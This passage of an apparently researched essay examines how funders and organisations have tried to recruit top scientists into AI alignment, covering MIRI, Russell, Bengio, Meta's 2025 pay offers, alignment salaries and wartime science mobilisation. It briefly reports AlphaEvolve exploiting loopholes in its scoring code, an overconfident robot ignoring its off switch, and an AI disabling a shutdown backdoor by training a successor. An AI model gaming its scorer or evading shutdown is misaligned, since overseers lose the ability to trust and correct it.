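Some participants were, or became, the kind of mathematician that recruiters want. John Baez, a well-known mathematical physicist, attended in December 2013 and wrote two blog posts about it. Will Sawin, then a graduate student at Princeton, attended twice that year and is now a leading number theorist. Jeremy Hahn, who wrote one of the seven reports, became a topologist at MIT and in 2023 helped to disprove the telescope conjecture, which had been open for about 40 years. All three went back to their own subjects. MIRI could find exceptional young mathematicians and interest them for a week, but it didn't keep them. We don't know whether an offer of $1 million a year, which MIRI could not have afforded, would have kept Sawin or Hahn.

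Others stayed in the field. Leike attended a workshop as a student in 2013, nine years before he wrote to Aaronson. Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who now lead research at Anthropic, came to later events, Hubinger as an intern. Many of those who stayed might have entered alignment anyway, so the workshops deserve only part of the credit.

MIRI's most admired result also came from someone it met at a workshop. Scott Garrabrant was a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA when he attended one in May 2015. The following year he and four coauthors published "Logical Induction", which MIRI described as a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone proves them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on what will turn out to be provable. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with realistic computing power can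 make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Coauthor Tsvi Benson-Tilsen later turned from alignment to reprogenetics.

Experts have struggled to say how much any of this helps. In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five of MIRI's results and reported that it and others in effective altruism found MIRI's impact hard to assess. It gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised "Logical Induction". Since then machine learning has advanced through methods that draw little on formal logic, and in 2024 MIRI made communication and policy a higher priority than research.

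### The 2015 grants and Stuart Russell

Professors applied when somebody offered grants. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded to reduce catastrophic risks. The institute had just brought leading AI researchers and worried outsiders together at a conference in Puerto Rico. It then invited proposals for research to keep AI beneficial, and nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

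This contradicts Yudkowsky less than it seems to. The institute let applicants propose their own projects, and most chose projects close to their existing work. Percy Liang of Stanford studied how to make machine learning more reliable. With his students Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt, he developed a method for proving that an image classifier would withstand tampering. For one small network that classified handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could push the error rate above 35 percent. This was a real advance in a subject Liang already knew, but the network was far simpler than the systems that worry alignment researchers.

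A funder could not expect a professor to start a new career for $190,000, but that sum could pay for a graduate student, and students are freer to change direction. Steinhardt, who attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop, now runs his own research group at Berkeley and works largely on AI safety.

Stuart Russell also received one of the 2015 grants. He coauthored the standard textbook on AI, which since its first edition in 1995 had discussed what would happen if the field succeeded. By 2014 he was publicly warning about machines that pursue the wrong goals, so he was already convinced of the risk but needed money for a laboratory. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he leads at Berkeley.

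Russell's approach is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In a 2016 paper, he and three colleagues modeled this as a game in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. A 2017 sequel applied the idea to an off switch. Let U be the value to the person of an action the robot might take, with 0 for doing nothing. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is E[U], the average over everything it considers possible. If it waits, and the person allows the action only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either E[U] or 0.

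Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth 6. A robot designed this way therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, pointed out that a robot with mistaken beliefs about human preferences can become confident enough to ignore the person. The argument also depends on the person judging correctly, and no one has yet built a powerful system this way.

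The center's alumni may matter more than its theorems. Rohin Shah, who did his PhD there, helps lead alignment research at Google DeepMind, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of both papers, became a professor at MIT. Daniel Filan, another of its students, started a podcast on alignment research. Filan (2023) interviewed Aaronson about "reform" AI alignment, Aaronson's term for his alternative to the traditional view of the problem.

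Russell's earlier work was also close to AI safety. He had studied since the 1990s how a machine can infer someone's goals from their behavior, so he could apply his expertise immediately.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, are the most eminent people to have taken up AI safety. Both did so without being paid to, after becoming alarmed in early 2023 by how capable language models had become.

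Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Since then he has given interviews, signed open letters and advised politicians, and he often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, which brought him a larger audience. He has made the danger much harder to dismiss as science fiction, but he has not set up an alignment research program and should not be counted as a recruit to one.

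Bengio, who is 16 years younger, has done both. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence and has the support of many governments. He also changed his research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors and more than a dozen researchers. He then handed over the scientific directorship of Mila, the large AI institute he founded.

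LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. One use would be as a guard on other AIs, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. The danger is that the estimate could be wrong. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and six colleagues proposed looking for theories that fit the evidence reasonably well and predict the most harm, and they proved that under certain assumptions this gives a cautious upper limit on the true risk. Turning the theorem into a working system requires getting reliable estimates from large neural networks, and most of that work remains to be done.

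Bengio is the best example of what recruiters hope for, a scientist at the top of his field who moved most of his effort to alignment and brought money and students with him. But he is an expert in the technology he wants to make safe, and he came because of what he saw it do. Offers of pay did not influence his decision, although donors funded the laboratory once he had made it.

### Government grants and short fellowships

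The British government has made the largest recent attempt to bring in outsiders. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, with £15 million from public, corporate and philanthropic sources. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million. The institute published a list of open questions for people in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, so applicants could look for one that suited their training. This is much closer to what Aaronson asked for than a general appeal to work on AI safety.

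By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined it, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries from several hundred applications. The fund could give these projects an average of at most £450,000 each, enough to pay about seven of Colbourn's fellows for a year. Most of the projects began in 2026, so it is too early to judge their results.

One of the fund's advisers is Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on cryptography and helped invent the interactive proofs that OpenAI hoped Aaronson could use. Her research had already moved toward alignment. In 2022 she and three colleagues argued that the maker of certain machine learning models could hide a backdoor in them that no efficient test would find. Aaronson points out that a backdoor could also be useful if it let people shut down a dangerous AI with a secret command. He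 adds that other researchers have since found technical problems with the paper, and that an AI might disable a backdoor without finding it, for instance by training a successor that lacked one.

Smaller programs recruit younger people. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, takes visiting researchers for about ten weeks and looks for graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. It makes permanent offers to those who fit. PIBBSS, a fellowship that began in 2022, has paired researchers from subjects such as physics and biology with mentors in alignment. A short visit lets both sides find out whether a researcher enjoys the work before the researcher leaves a university job.

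By late 2026, no Fields medalist appeared to have taken a full-time position in alignment.

### Approaches to Terence Tao

Little is publicly known about approaches to Tao beyond his conversation with Hassabis and the contact that P. heard was coming in 2022. No account of that contact has appeared. Yudkowsky said MIRI was willing to hire Tao but didn't describe any attempt to do so. No one has reported that Tao received or refused a definite offer, so the frequent claim that he can't be bought is a guess.

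He has spent a good deal of time on AI in other ways. In 2023 he helped lead a working group on generative AI for President Biden's council of science advisers, which considered both risks and benefits. His public comments on AI have mostly been about mathematics rather than human extinction.

Some of Tao's own research has come close to alignment, though. In 2025 he and three coauthors tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by repeatedly rewriting computer programs. It was very good at exploiting loopholes in the code that scored its answers, so they had to write that code more carefully. A system that scores well without doing what its users wanted is a small example of the alignment problem, and Tao ran into it while working on something he enjoyed. A letter asking him how to prove that a scoring rule has no such loopholes would have a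 better chance of recruiting him than one telling him the world is in danger.

Tao might also be more interested in money for an institute than in money for himself. When the US government suspended research grants to UCLA in the summer of 2025, he campaigned publicly to keep the university's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics open. A funder who liked Colbourn's idea of paying for an institute could offer to support this one for several years in return for a program there on the mathematics of alignment, with Tao as one of the organizers. That would take much less time from his own research than a full-time fellowship would.

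### What the efforts produced

The following table sorts the results into technical work, new researchers and public credibility.

| Effort | Technical results | New researchers | Public credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2022 onward | Watermarking; early work on theory | A small group in Austin | Some, among theorists |
| MIRI's workshops, 2012–2018 | "Logical Induction"; results in logic | Soares, Garrabrant and others | Little |
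| 2015 grants | Many papers near the grantees' own fields | Mostly students | Considerable, within AI |
| Russell's center, 2016 onward | Theory of machines uncertain about human goals | Several who now lead research | High |
| Hinton, 2023 onward | None on alignment | Unknown | Very high |
| Bengio, 2023 onward | Theory of cautious AI; system unfinished | More than a dozen staff at LawZero | Very high |
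| Alignment Project, 2025 onward | Too early to judge | Teams on 60 projects | Some |

Baez, Sawin and Hahn belong under a fourth heading, no lasting engagement, and so does Tao so far.

None of the technical results has solved a central part of alignment, but nobody else's work has either. The eminent newcomers have been more reliably useful as teachers and as proof that a serious person can work on the subject. When Aaronson joined OpenAI, several commenters on *scott aaronson is joining openai to work on ai safety* thought his example would matter more than his research, because professors bring their students and make it easier for other professors to follow. Another warned that fame in one field might not impress people in machine learning. One commenter, who had once thought that only geniuses could help such a young field, now preferred to pay for many doctoral students and promise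 nearly two-thirds of them permanent jobs.

If students are the main benefit, a funder should prefer a mid-career professor to a retired laureate and pay for the professor's group too. Supporting someone like Aaronson and five students for three years might cost $2 million to $3 million, about half of what Colbourn would pay one fellow for a year. Some of the students would still be working 30 years later.

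All of this evidence comes from people whose decisions became public. A professor who ignores a stranger's email leaves no record, and a funder whose offer was refused has little reason to embarrass either side by announcing it. MIRI's 2013 figures are a rare exception because they show how many people came as well as how many stayed, but they cover only people who were curious enough to attend. Aaronson and Russell already knew the subject, so we can learn almost nothing from their cases about how a mathematician with no previous interest would respond to an offer.

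No one in alignment has tested an offer as large as the $5 million annual fee that Colbourn proposed, either. The $30 million for LawZero pays for an entire organization, and the 2015 grants were about one twenty-sixth of Colbourn's fee. Yudkowsky's professors may have refused sums not much larger than their salaries.

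## What did the 2025 bidding for AI researchers do to the cost of recruiting for alignment?

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers far more than the $5 million a year that Colbourn had proposed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was assembling a team called Meta Superintelligence Labs to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Lutz (2025) noted that he reportedly kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted. Most of them worked on making AI more powerful, but alignment groups also need people with their skills in training and testing large models.

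### What Meta offered

The most famous figure came from Sam Altman, the head of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, the median pay of chief executives at large American companies was $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*). According to a WIRED report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Bosworth said that a small number of leadership roles did command a premium, but that the $100 million was not a signing bonus. A researcher whom Meta had just hired from OpenAI also denied receiving one (Bort and Temkin, 2025, *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*).

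Altman and Bosworth may have been describing the same offers. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* relays an unsourced WIRED claim that some people could earn $100 million in their first year as part of larger multi-year deals. A signing bonus rewards joining, whereas much of a multi-year package usually consists of shares that vest in stages, so an employee who leaves early loses the unvested ones. The value of the shares also changes with the company's share price.

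Matt Deitke's contract with Meta is the best-known example. Deitke, a 24-year-old co-founder of the startup Vercept, turned down $125 million and then reportedly accepted twice as much after Zuckerberg approached him personally (Kumar, 2025, *Meta just offered ₹2,196 crore to a 24-year-old AI prodigy*). Storyboard18, citing the *New York Times*, put the package at about $250 million in stock and cash over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Bloomberg reported more than $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led a model-building team at Apple, though neither his contract nor Deitke's is public.

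Zuckerberg argued to the technology publication The Information that a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to hire the 50 or 70 best researchers. Meta spent roughly $70 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, so a researcher who made that spending 0.1 percent more productive would be worth about $70 million a year. An alignment charity may value a discovery just as highly, but it has no comparable spending to make more productive and no revenue to cover the cost of the discovery afterward.

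### Who refused, and who left

Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within two weeks, OpenAI researchers were leaving for Meta. Sternlicht (2025) judged Altman's claim at least partly wrong in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was adjusting its pay. In August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 employees special bonuses, worth millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers.

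Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, seemed better able to keep its staff. In July 2025 WIRED reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the lab's roughly 50 employees, that one offer exceeded $1 billion over several years, and that nobody had accepted. Meta disputed the details. WIRED's sources mentioned doubts about the leadership of Meta's new team and about the products Meta wanted to build. The lab's employees also owned part of the startup, which investors had just valued at $12 billion.

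Some of them changed their minds. Andrew Tulloch, one of the startup's co-founders, joined Meta that October. By April 2026 Meta had reportedly hired five members of the founding team, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*, or at least seven, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab, Snags Founding Engineers* (2026). Deitke had also refused at first. One refusal therefore doesn't prove to a funder that someone can't be hired at any price.

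Some of Meta's recruits soon left. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI in less than a month. Tulloch left in September 2026, after less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had waited until the company launched its new models, but could not establish why he was leaving. Luke Metz changed employers twice in 2026, returning from Thinking Machines to OpenAI early in the year and moving to Meta in August, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. There appears to be no reliable count of how many of Meta's 2025 recruits had left by late 2026, and news coverage probably overrepresents departures by famous people.

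Anthropic is the most interesting case for alignment because concern about AI risk is part of why many people work there. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2025 that some of his staff had turned Meta down and that he would not break the company's pay scale to match individual offers. He thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that money couldn't buy it. Earlier that year, the venture capital firm SignalFire had found that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Those figures predate Meta's largest offers, and Amodei had an interest in describing his staff as loyal. At least one Anthropic engineer, Joel Pobar, went to Meta.

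Staying at Anthropic also turned out to be very profitable. In spring 2025 the company was buying back employees' shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put its valuation at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. That is 24 times as much, although each share gained less because Anthropic issued new ones in between. A researcher who refused Meta and kept $5 million of Anthropic shares could easily have ended up with tens of millions. Nobody could count on this in 2025, but some who stayed must have hoped for it, so Anthropic's low turnover is only weak evidence that its staff would accept less money for the sake of safety.

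### What alignment research pays

Job advertisements show what less famous researchers can expect. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco, and its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, promises salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. In December 2025, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Security engineers could earn more, according to METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*.

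| Employer | Work | Advertised | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment research, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment research, London | February 2026 | £250,000–270,000 |
| METR | Research, Berkeley | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR | Security engineering, Berkeley | August 2026 | $328,000–579,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research, London | 2025 | £65,000–145,000 |

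The table leaves out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Anthropic has given many employees options to buy shares at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.89 across all outstanding options, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which drew on the company's stock market filing. In April 2026 Anthropic let some employees and other shareholders sell at about $25.91 a share. The company went public at $83, so the gain on an average option rose from about $23 to about $80 in seven months.

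The options were worth a total of $98 billion in June 2026, after subtracting the cost of exercising them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September, so an equal split would give each $18.5 million. The actual split is certainly far from equal, because the company had only 940 employees at the end of 2024 and the early ones got their options at much lower prices. The filing does not show how much alignment researchers hold.

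### One market or two?

If alignment researchers belong to the same labor market as other AI researchers, safety groups have to match company pay or lose staff. But if they form a separate market, where people accept less because they care about the mission, Meta's offers hardly affect what a safety group has to pay.

METR's recent advertisements suggest a single market, at least for salaries. An older one, still online in April 2025, listed a range of $158,000 to $276,000. The range rose by about 60 percent within a year, though the jobs were not identical. In the March 2026 advertisement, METR added that it might pay exceptional researchers "much higher" sums.

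METR seems to have been catching up with company salaries rather than following them upward. In 2024 the Anthropic advertisement *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* offered $280,000 to $600,000, and the midpoint of that range is slightly higher than the 2026 midpoint. The bidding for a few dozen stars therefore had no visible effect on the salaries Anthropic advertises for alignment. It may have affected share awards, which the advertisements don't specify.

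Once shares are included, the market looks divided between employers like OpenAI and Anthropic and much lower-paying ones like METR and the British institute. Someone who takes a research job at METR instead of an average package at OpenAI gives up shares worth more than three times the top of METR's salary range. The British institute's highest advertised salary is 58 percent of the lowest that Anthropic offers in the same city. METR and the institute still attract good people. METR also offers security engineers about 30 percent more than researchers, which may mean that researchers accept lower pay because they value the mission, or that good security engineers are harder to find.

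Some of the people most committed to safety have joined AI companies anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed later that year, although his farewell essay called the job he was leaving a rare opportunity. Both left a funder rather than a research group, and nobody appears to have counted how many researchers move in each direction. Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, left to start a nonprofit instead.

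Caring about the mission can even make people harder for a charity to hire. Anthropic matches shares that employees have pledged to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A longer-serving researcher who gives away $1 million of shares therefore sends $4 million to charity. Someone with no interest in personal wealth could reasonably conclude that they would help alignment more by staying at Anthropic and paying for several researchers elsewhere. A higher salary would do little to persuade this person to leave, so a nonprofit that wants to hire them has to offer more useful work.

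The bidding probably raised the cost of hiring people with experience at leading AI companies much more than the cost of hiring mathematicians. A number theorist would otherwise usually earn a professor's salary, although AI companies have begun to hire number theorists too. An offer that would barely interest a leading model builder could still be several times a number theorist's current salary.

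### What one nine-figure package would buy

Deitke's reported package is worth $62.5 million a year. A safety nonprofit might pay a researcher $350,000 a year, the middle of METR's range, and spend $500,000 in total once benefits, office space and administration are included. At that cost, the package would fund 125 researchers for four years, equal to about a fifth of the whole field's technical staff in September 2025. It would fund nearly 180 if salaries were the only cost. Neither figure includes computing, which Deitke's counterpart in alignment would also need.

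If the researchers' contributions simply add up, the single hire has to achieve 125 times as much as an average one. The lognormal model from earlier sections shows how unusual such a person would be. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a candidate's record exceeds the average researcher's. The expected output, as a multiple of the average, is

exp(rσz − r²σ²/2)

where σ is again the inequality of output and r the correlation between record and log output. The next table sets r at 0.82, the Q-factor model's value for established physicists, and shows how rare a record would justify each price. Colbourn's fee is equivalent to ten researchers.

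| Inequality of output (σ) | For $250 million over four years | For $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 billion researchers | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 2 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 75 |

If σ is 1, nobody alive is worth the larger package. If it is 2, perhaps a few hundred of the world's several million researchers are. Colbourn's fee looks much more sensible, because a funder could find someone with a one-in-150 record in any large discipline. But the true σ for alignment is unknown, and recruits from other fields would need rarer records than the table suggests, because those records predict less about their alignment work.

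Other assumptions favor the star. A group of 125 people would duplicate some of each other's work. If they achieved only as much as 30 people working without overlap, the larger package would be justified at one in 2,800 with a σ of 1.5. But diminishing returns don't help the star if the field slows down because it has used up its easy problems, since one brilliant person then faces the same hard problems as a large group.

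Whether the funder is seeking a rare breakthrough matters even more than the overlap. In the citation model, a paper by the best physicist in 10,000 was about 200 times as likely as a median physicist's to reach 200 citations, so paying one researcher even $62.5 million a year might be justified if the goal is a rare breakthrough. But all of that money would then depend on one person's choice of problem. The same money spread over 125 people could support every school of alignment research and leave enough to replace those who did badly.

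### Are people or money scarcer?

*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update from alignment's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), states that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed more than in all of 2025.

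Much of this money will go to hiring. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to budget for computing and for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". It approved $160 million for Resolution, Irving's new alignment organization, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. At $500,000 a year per researcher, Resolution's grant would pay for 320 researcher-years of work.

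A funder that has trouble spending its money will naturally say people are scarce. The fellowships still reject most of their applicants, so the shortage is mainly of experienced researchers who can lead a project or supervise beginners. Higher pay can draw these researchers out of companies, but it can't give someone ten years of experience in one year. Coefficient Giving also says its staff's time is the main limit on its work. More money would not immediately fix that, because someone has to find and judge the projects.

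Far more money may arrive soon. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the November 2026 price, according to KSL. TechCrunch separately estimated Anthropic's other charitable commitments at up to $156 billion. UA.News summarizes that estimate as about $80 billion for a fund that owns 5 percent of the company, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares.

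80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites a wider estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that Anthropic's staff and the charitable foundation that owns part of OpenAI could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

Only part of this money will reach alignment. The 5 percent fund is meant to increase AI's benefits to humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers. Employees can choose any charity, and global health and animal welfare groups are also preparing for donations. The founders' promises are voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. The shares fell below their initial price within a week of the listing, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027.

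If 5 percent of the employees' pledges and the matching shares went to technical alignment over ten years, the field would receive $380 million a year. That would pay for 760 researchers at $500,000 each, more than the field's whole technical staff in September 2025. Donors on this scale could afford a few offers like Meta's, but if they all bid for the same experienced people, much of the money would go into higher pay for researchers who already work on alignment.

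One of Coefficient Giving's smaller grants provided an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist with a Fields Medal, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after first talking to him. The $10 million is less than Deitke would earn in two months of his first year if the reported $100 million is right. Tsimerman can also explain the problem to other mathematicians as a respected colleague, which the strangers who drafted emails to Tao could not. If the institute records everyone it approaches, including those who decline, it could finally show how many mathematicians at this level are willing to move.

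## What does wartime mobilization of scientists show?

During the Second World War, the United States moved many of its leading scientists onto new problems without offering any of them large sums of money. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to let a small committee of scientists organize weapons research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that by October 1941, two months before the country entered the war, this research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Some had moved to new laboratories, but others may only have had a small contract at their own university, so the share who had dropped their earlier work was lower. Even so, no recruiting effort for AI alignment has involved nearly as large a share of a field's top scientists.

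### How Washington found its scientists

In 1941 the committee became part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led. OSRD paid universities and companies to do most of the research. A typical contract named a problem and a date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. Contracts were short, often about six months, and OSRD extended them if the work went well. Research usually began on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

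Contractors worked without profit. OSRD repaid their expenses and added an allowance for overhead, 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for companies, so that lending their best people would be worthwhile. Several companies refused contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions, so OSRD offered them first claim on the patents and kept a free license for military use. Colbourn's idea of paying UCLA as well as Tao follows similar reasoning, since an employer can obstruct a move the researcher wants.

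The committee's members first looked for researchers among people they knew. In the summer of 1940 they also surveyed universities about their staff, facilities and current research. They relied on the list so heavily that they nicknamed it "the Bible". A separate agency, the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, recorded several hundred thousand people on punched cards. The roster was more useful for finding specialists and junior staff than for choosing leaders, whom Bush and his colleagues usually knew already.

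Recruiting through personal networks was fast but narrow. Ten universities received more than 60 percent of OSRD's research money, and MIT alone received 23 percent. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that small companies, independent inventors and less famous universities had too small a part in the work. An alignment program that recruited through friends would have the same weakness.

Conscription gave younger scientists another reason to join. OSRD sought draft deferments for its contractors' staff, so a 25-year-old physicist on a radar project had a good chance of avoiding ordinary military service. No charity can offer a comparable incentive. But older professors, who were unlikely to be drafted, joined too.

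### Three wartime laboratories

| | Opened | Early staff | Staff at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory, MIT | November 1940 | About 20 | About 4,000 |
| Los Alamos | Spring 1943 | A few dozen scientists | Roughly 2,500 in mid-1945 |
| Bletchley Park | August 1939 | Under 200 | About 10,000, with its outstations |

The Radiation Laboratory developed radar, which detects distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. British scientists had just brought over the cavity magnetron, which made powerful short-wavelength radar possible. Many of the first recruits were nuclear physicists, and a nuclear physics conference at MIT that October gave the organizers a chance to approach them. The physicists knew little about radar, but building particle accelerators had taught them to handle powerful radio equipment.

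By January 1941 they were testing radar from the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The staff doubled every seven or eight months, on average, until 1945. The technical staff of alignment organizations recently took about three years to double.

Los Alamos designed the atomic bomb for the Army's Manhattan Project, which inherited nearly three years of nuclear fission research from the OSRD. The laboratory's director, the theoretical physicist Robert Oppenheimer, visited universities and other war laboratories to recruit people himself. He had to ask them to move with their families to an isolated, guarded site for work he could barely describe in advance.

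Some of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted set conditions. The Army had planned to make the scientists officers, but Robert Bacher, a leader of the radar work at the Radiation Laboratory, said he would resign if Los Alamos became a military organization, and the Army let them remain civilians. Isidor Rabi, another leader of the radar work, refused to move and came only as an adviser. By 1945 the Army had also sent about 1,800 soldiers with technical training, whom Oppenheimer did not have to persuade. Los Alamos tested its first bomb 27 months after the laboratory opened.

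Britain's code-breaking center at Bletchley Park also began by recruiting through personal contacts. Before the war its head, Alastair Denniston, asked acquaintances at Oxford and Cambridge to suggest "men of the Professor type" for an emergency list, and the Treasury agreed to pay them £600 a year. Alan Turing, a 27-year-old mathematician, arrived the day after Britain declared war. Recruits then brought in their friends and students.

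Poland had tested its candidates before hiring them. In 1929 its cipher bureau ran a code-breaking course for mathematics students at the University of Poznań, and it later hired three of the best. One of them, Marian Rejewski, worked out the wiring of Germany's Enigma cipher machine in 1932, and in July 1939 the Poles gave their methods to Britain and France. Alignment recruiters would do better to copy this course than Denniston's list, because a course lets recruiters see who can do the work before anyone gives up another career.

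Exceptional people made some of Bletchley's most important advances. Bill Tutte, who had studied chemistry before turning to mathematics, deduced the structure of a German cipher machine that nobody there had seen. But in October 1941, Turing and three colleagues wrote to Winston Churchill to ask for clerks and other ordinary staff, because a shortage of them was delaying the work. Churchill ordered his officials to provide them at once. Most of the people who eventually worked for Bletchley were women in such supporting jobs, and only a small minority were mathematicians.

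### How OSRD chose problems and what it spent

Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's scientists, the military and allied governments. Specialist sections turned them into proposals, a committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals and expert panels graded them. When nobody knew which method would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. In May 1942 it was pursuing five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, and it dropped the least promising ones as results came in.

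Bush's committee disagreed about whether fission was worth pursuing, so it asked physicists not deeply involved in the subject to review it. They recommended a much larger effort, and the program's head then requested three times as much money. Alignment funders could try this with mathematicians or physicists from outside the field, though these reviewers would have no agreed definition of the problem to start from.

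OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in its first fiscal year to $142.5 million in its third. By mid-1946 it had spent $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. That averages about $1.5 billion a year, not much more than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Private donors may soon be able to match OSRD's budget, though they cannot match its authority, and the same sum paid for more researchers in the 1940s, when real salaries were lower.

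OSRD mostly avoided basic research. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, thought it should be done before a crisis. Penicillin shows why he might have been right. The natural drug already worked, and the difficulty was growing enough mold. Monthly American output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. OSRD also coordinated an attempt by companies and universities to make penicillin synthetically, though it generally didn't fund the companies' share of the work. Some scientists promised results in months. The attempt failed, partly because the chemistry was unexpectedly hard, and OSRD closed the program once there was enough of the natural drug.

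### What lasted after 1945

To measure OSRD's longer effects, Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of all 2,254 of its contracts and linked the resulting inventions to American patents from 1930 to 1970. They compared clusters, each of which was one field of technology in one county. In simplified form, their model is

ln P(i,c,t) = β(t) × ln S(i,c) + α(i,c) + δ(t)

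where P is the number of patents in county i and field c in year t, and S is the share of the cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. The terms α and δ remove lasting differences between clusters and changes that affected every cluster in a given year. This leaves β to show how the link between wartime funding and patents changed over time.

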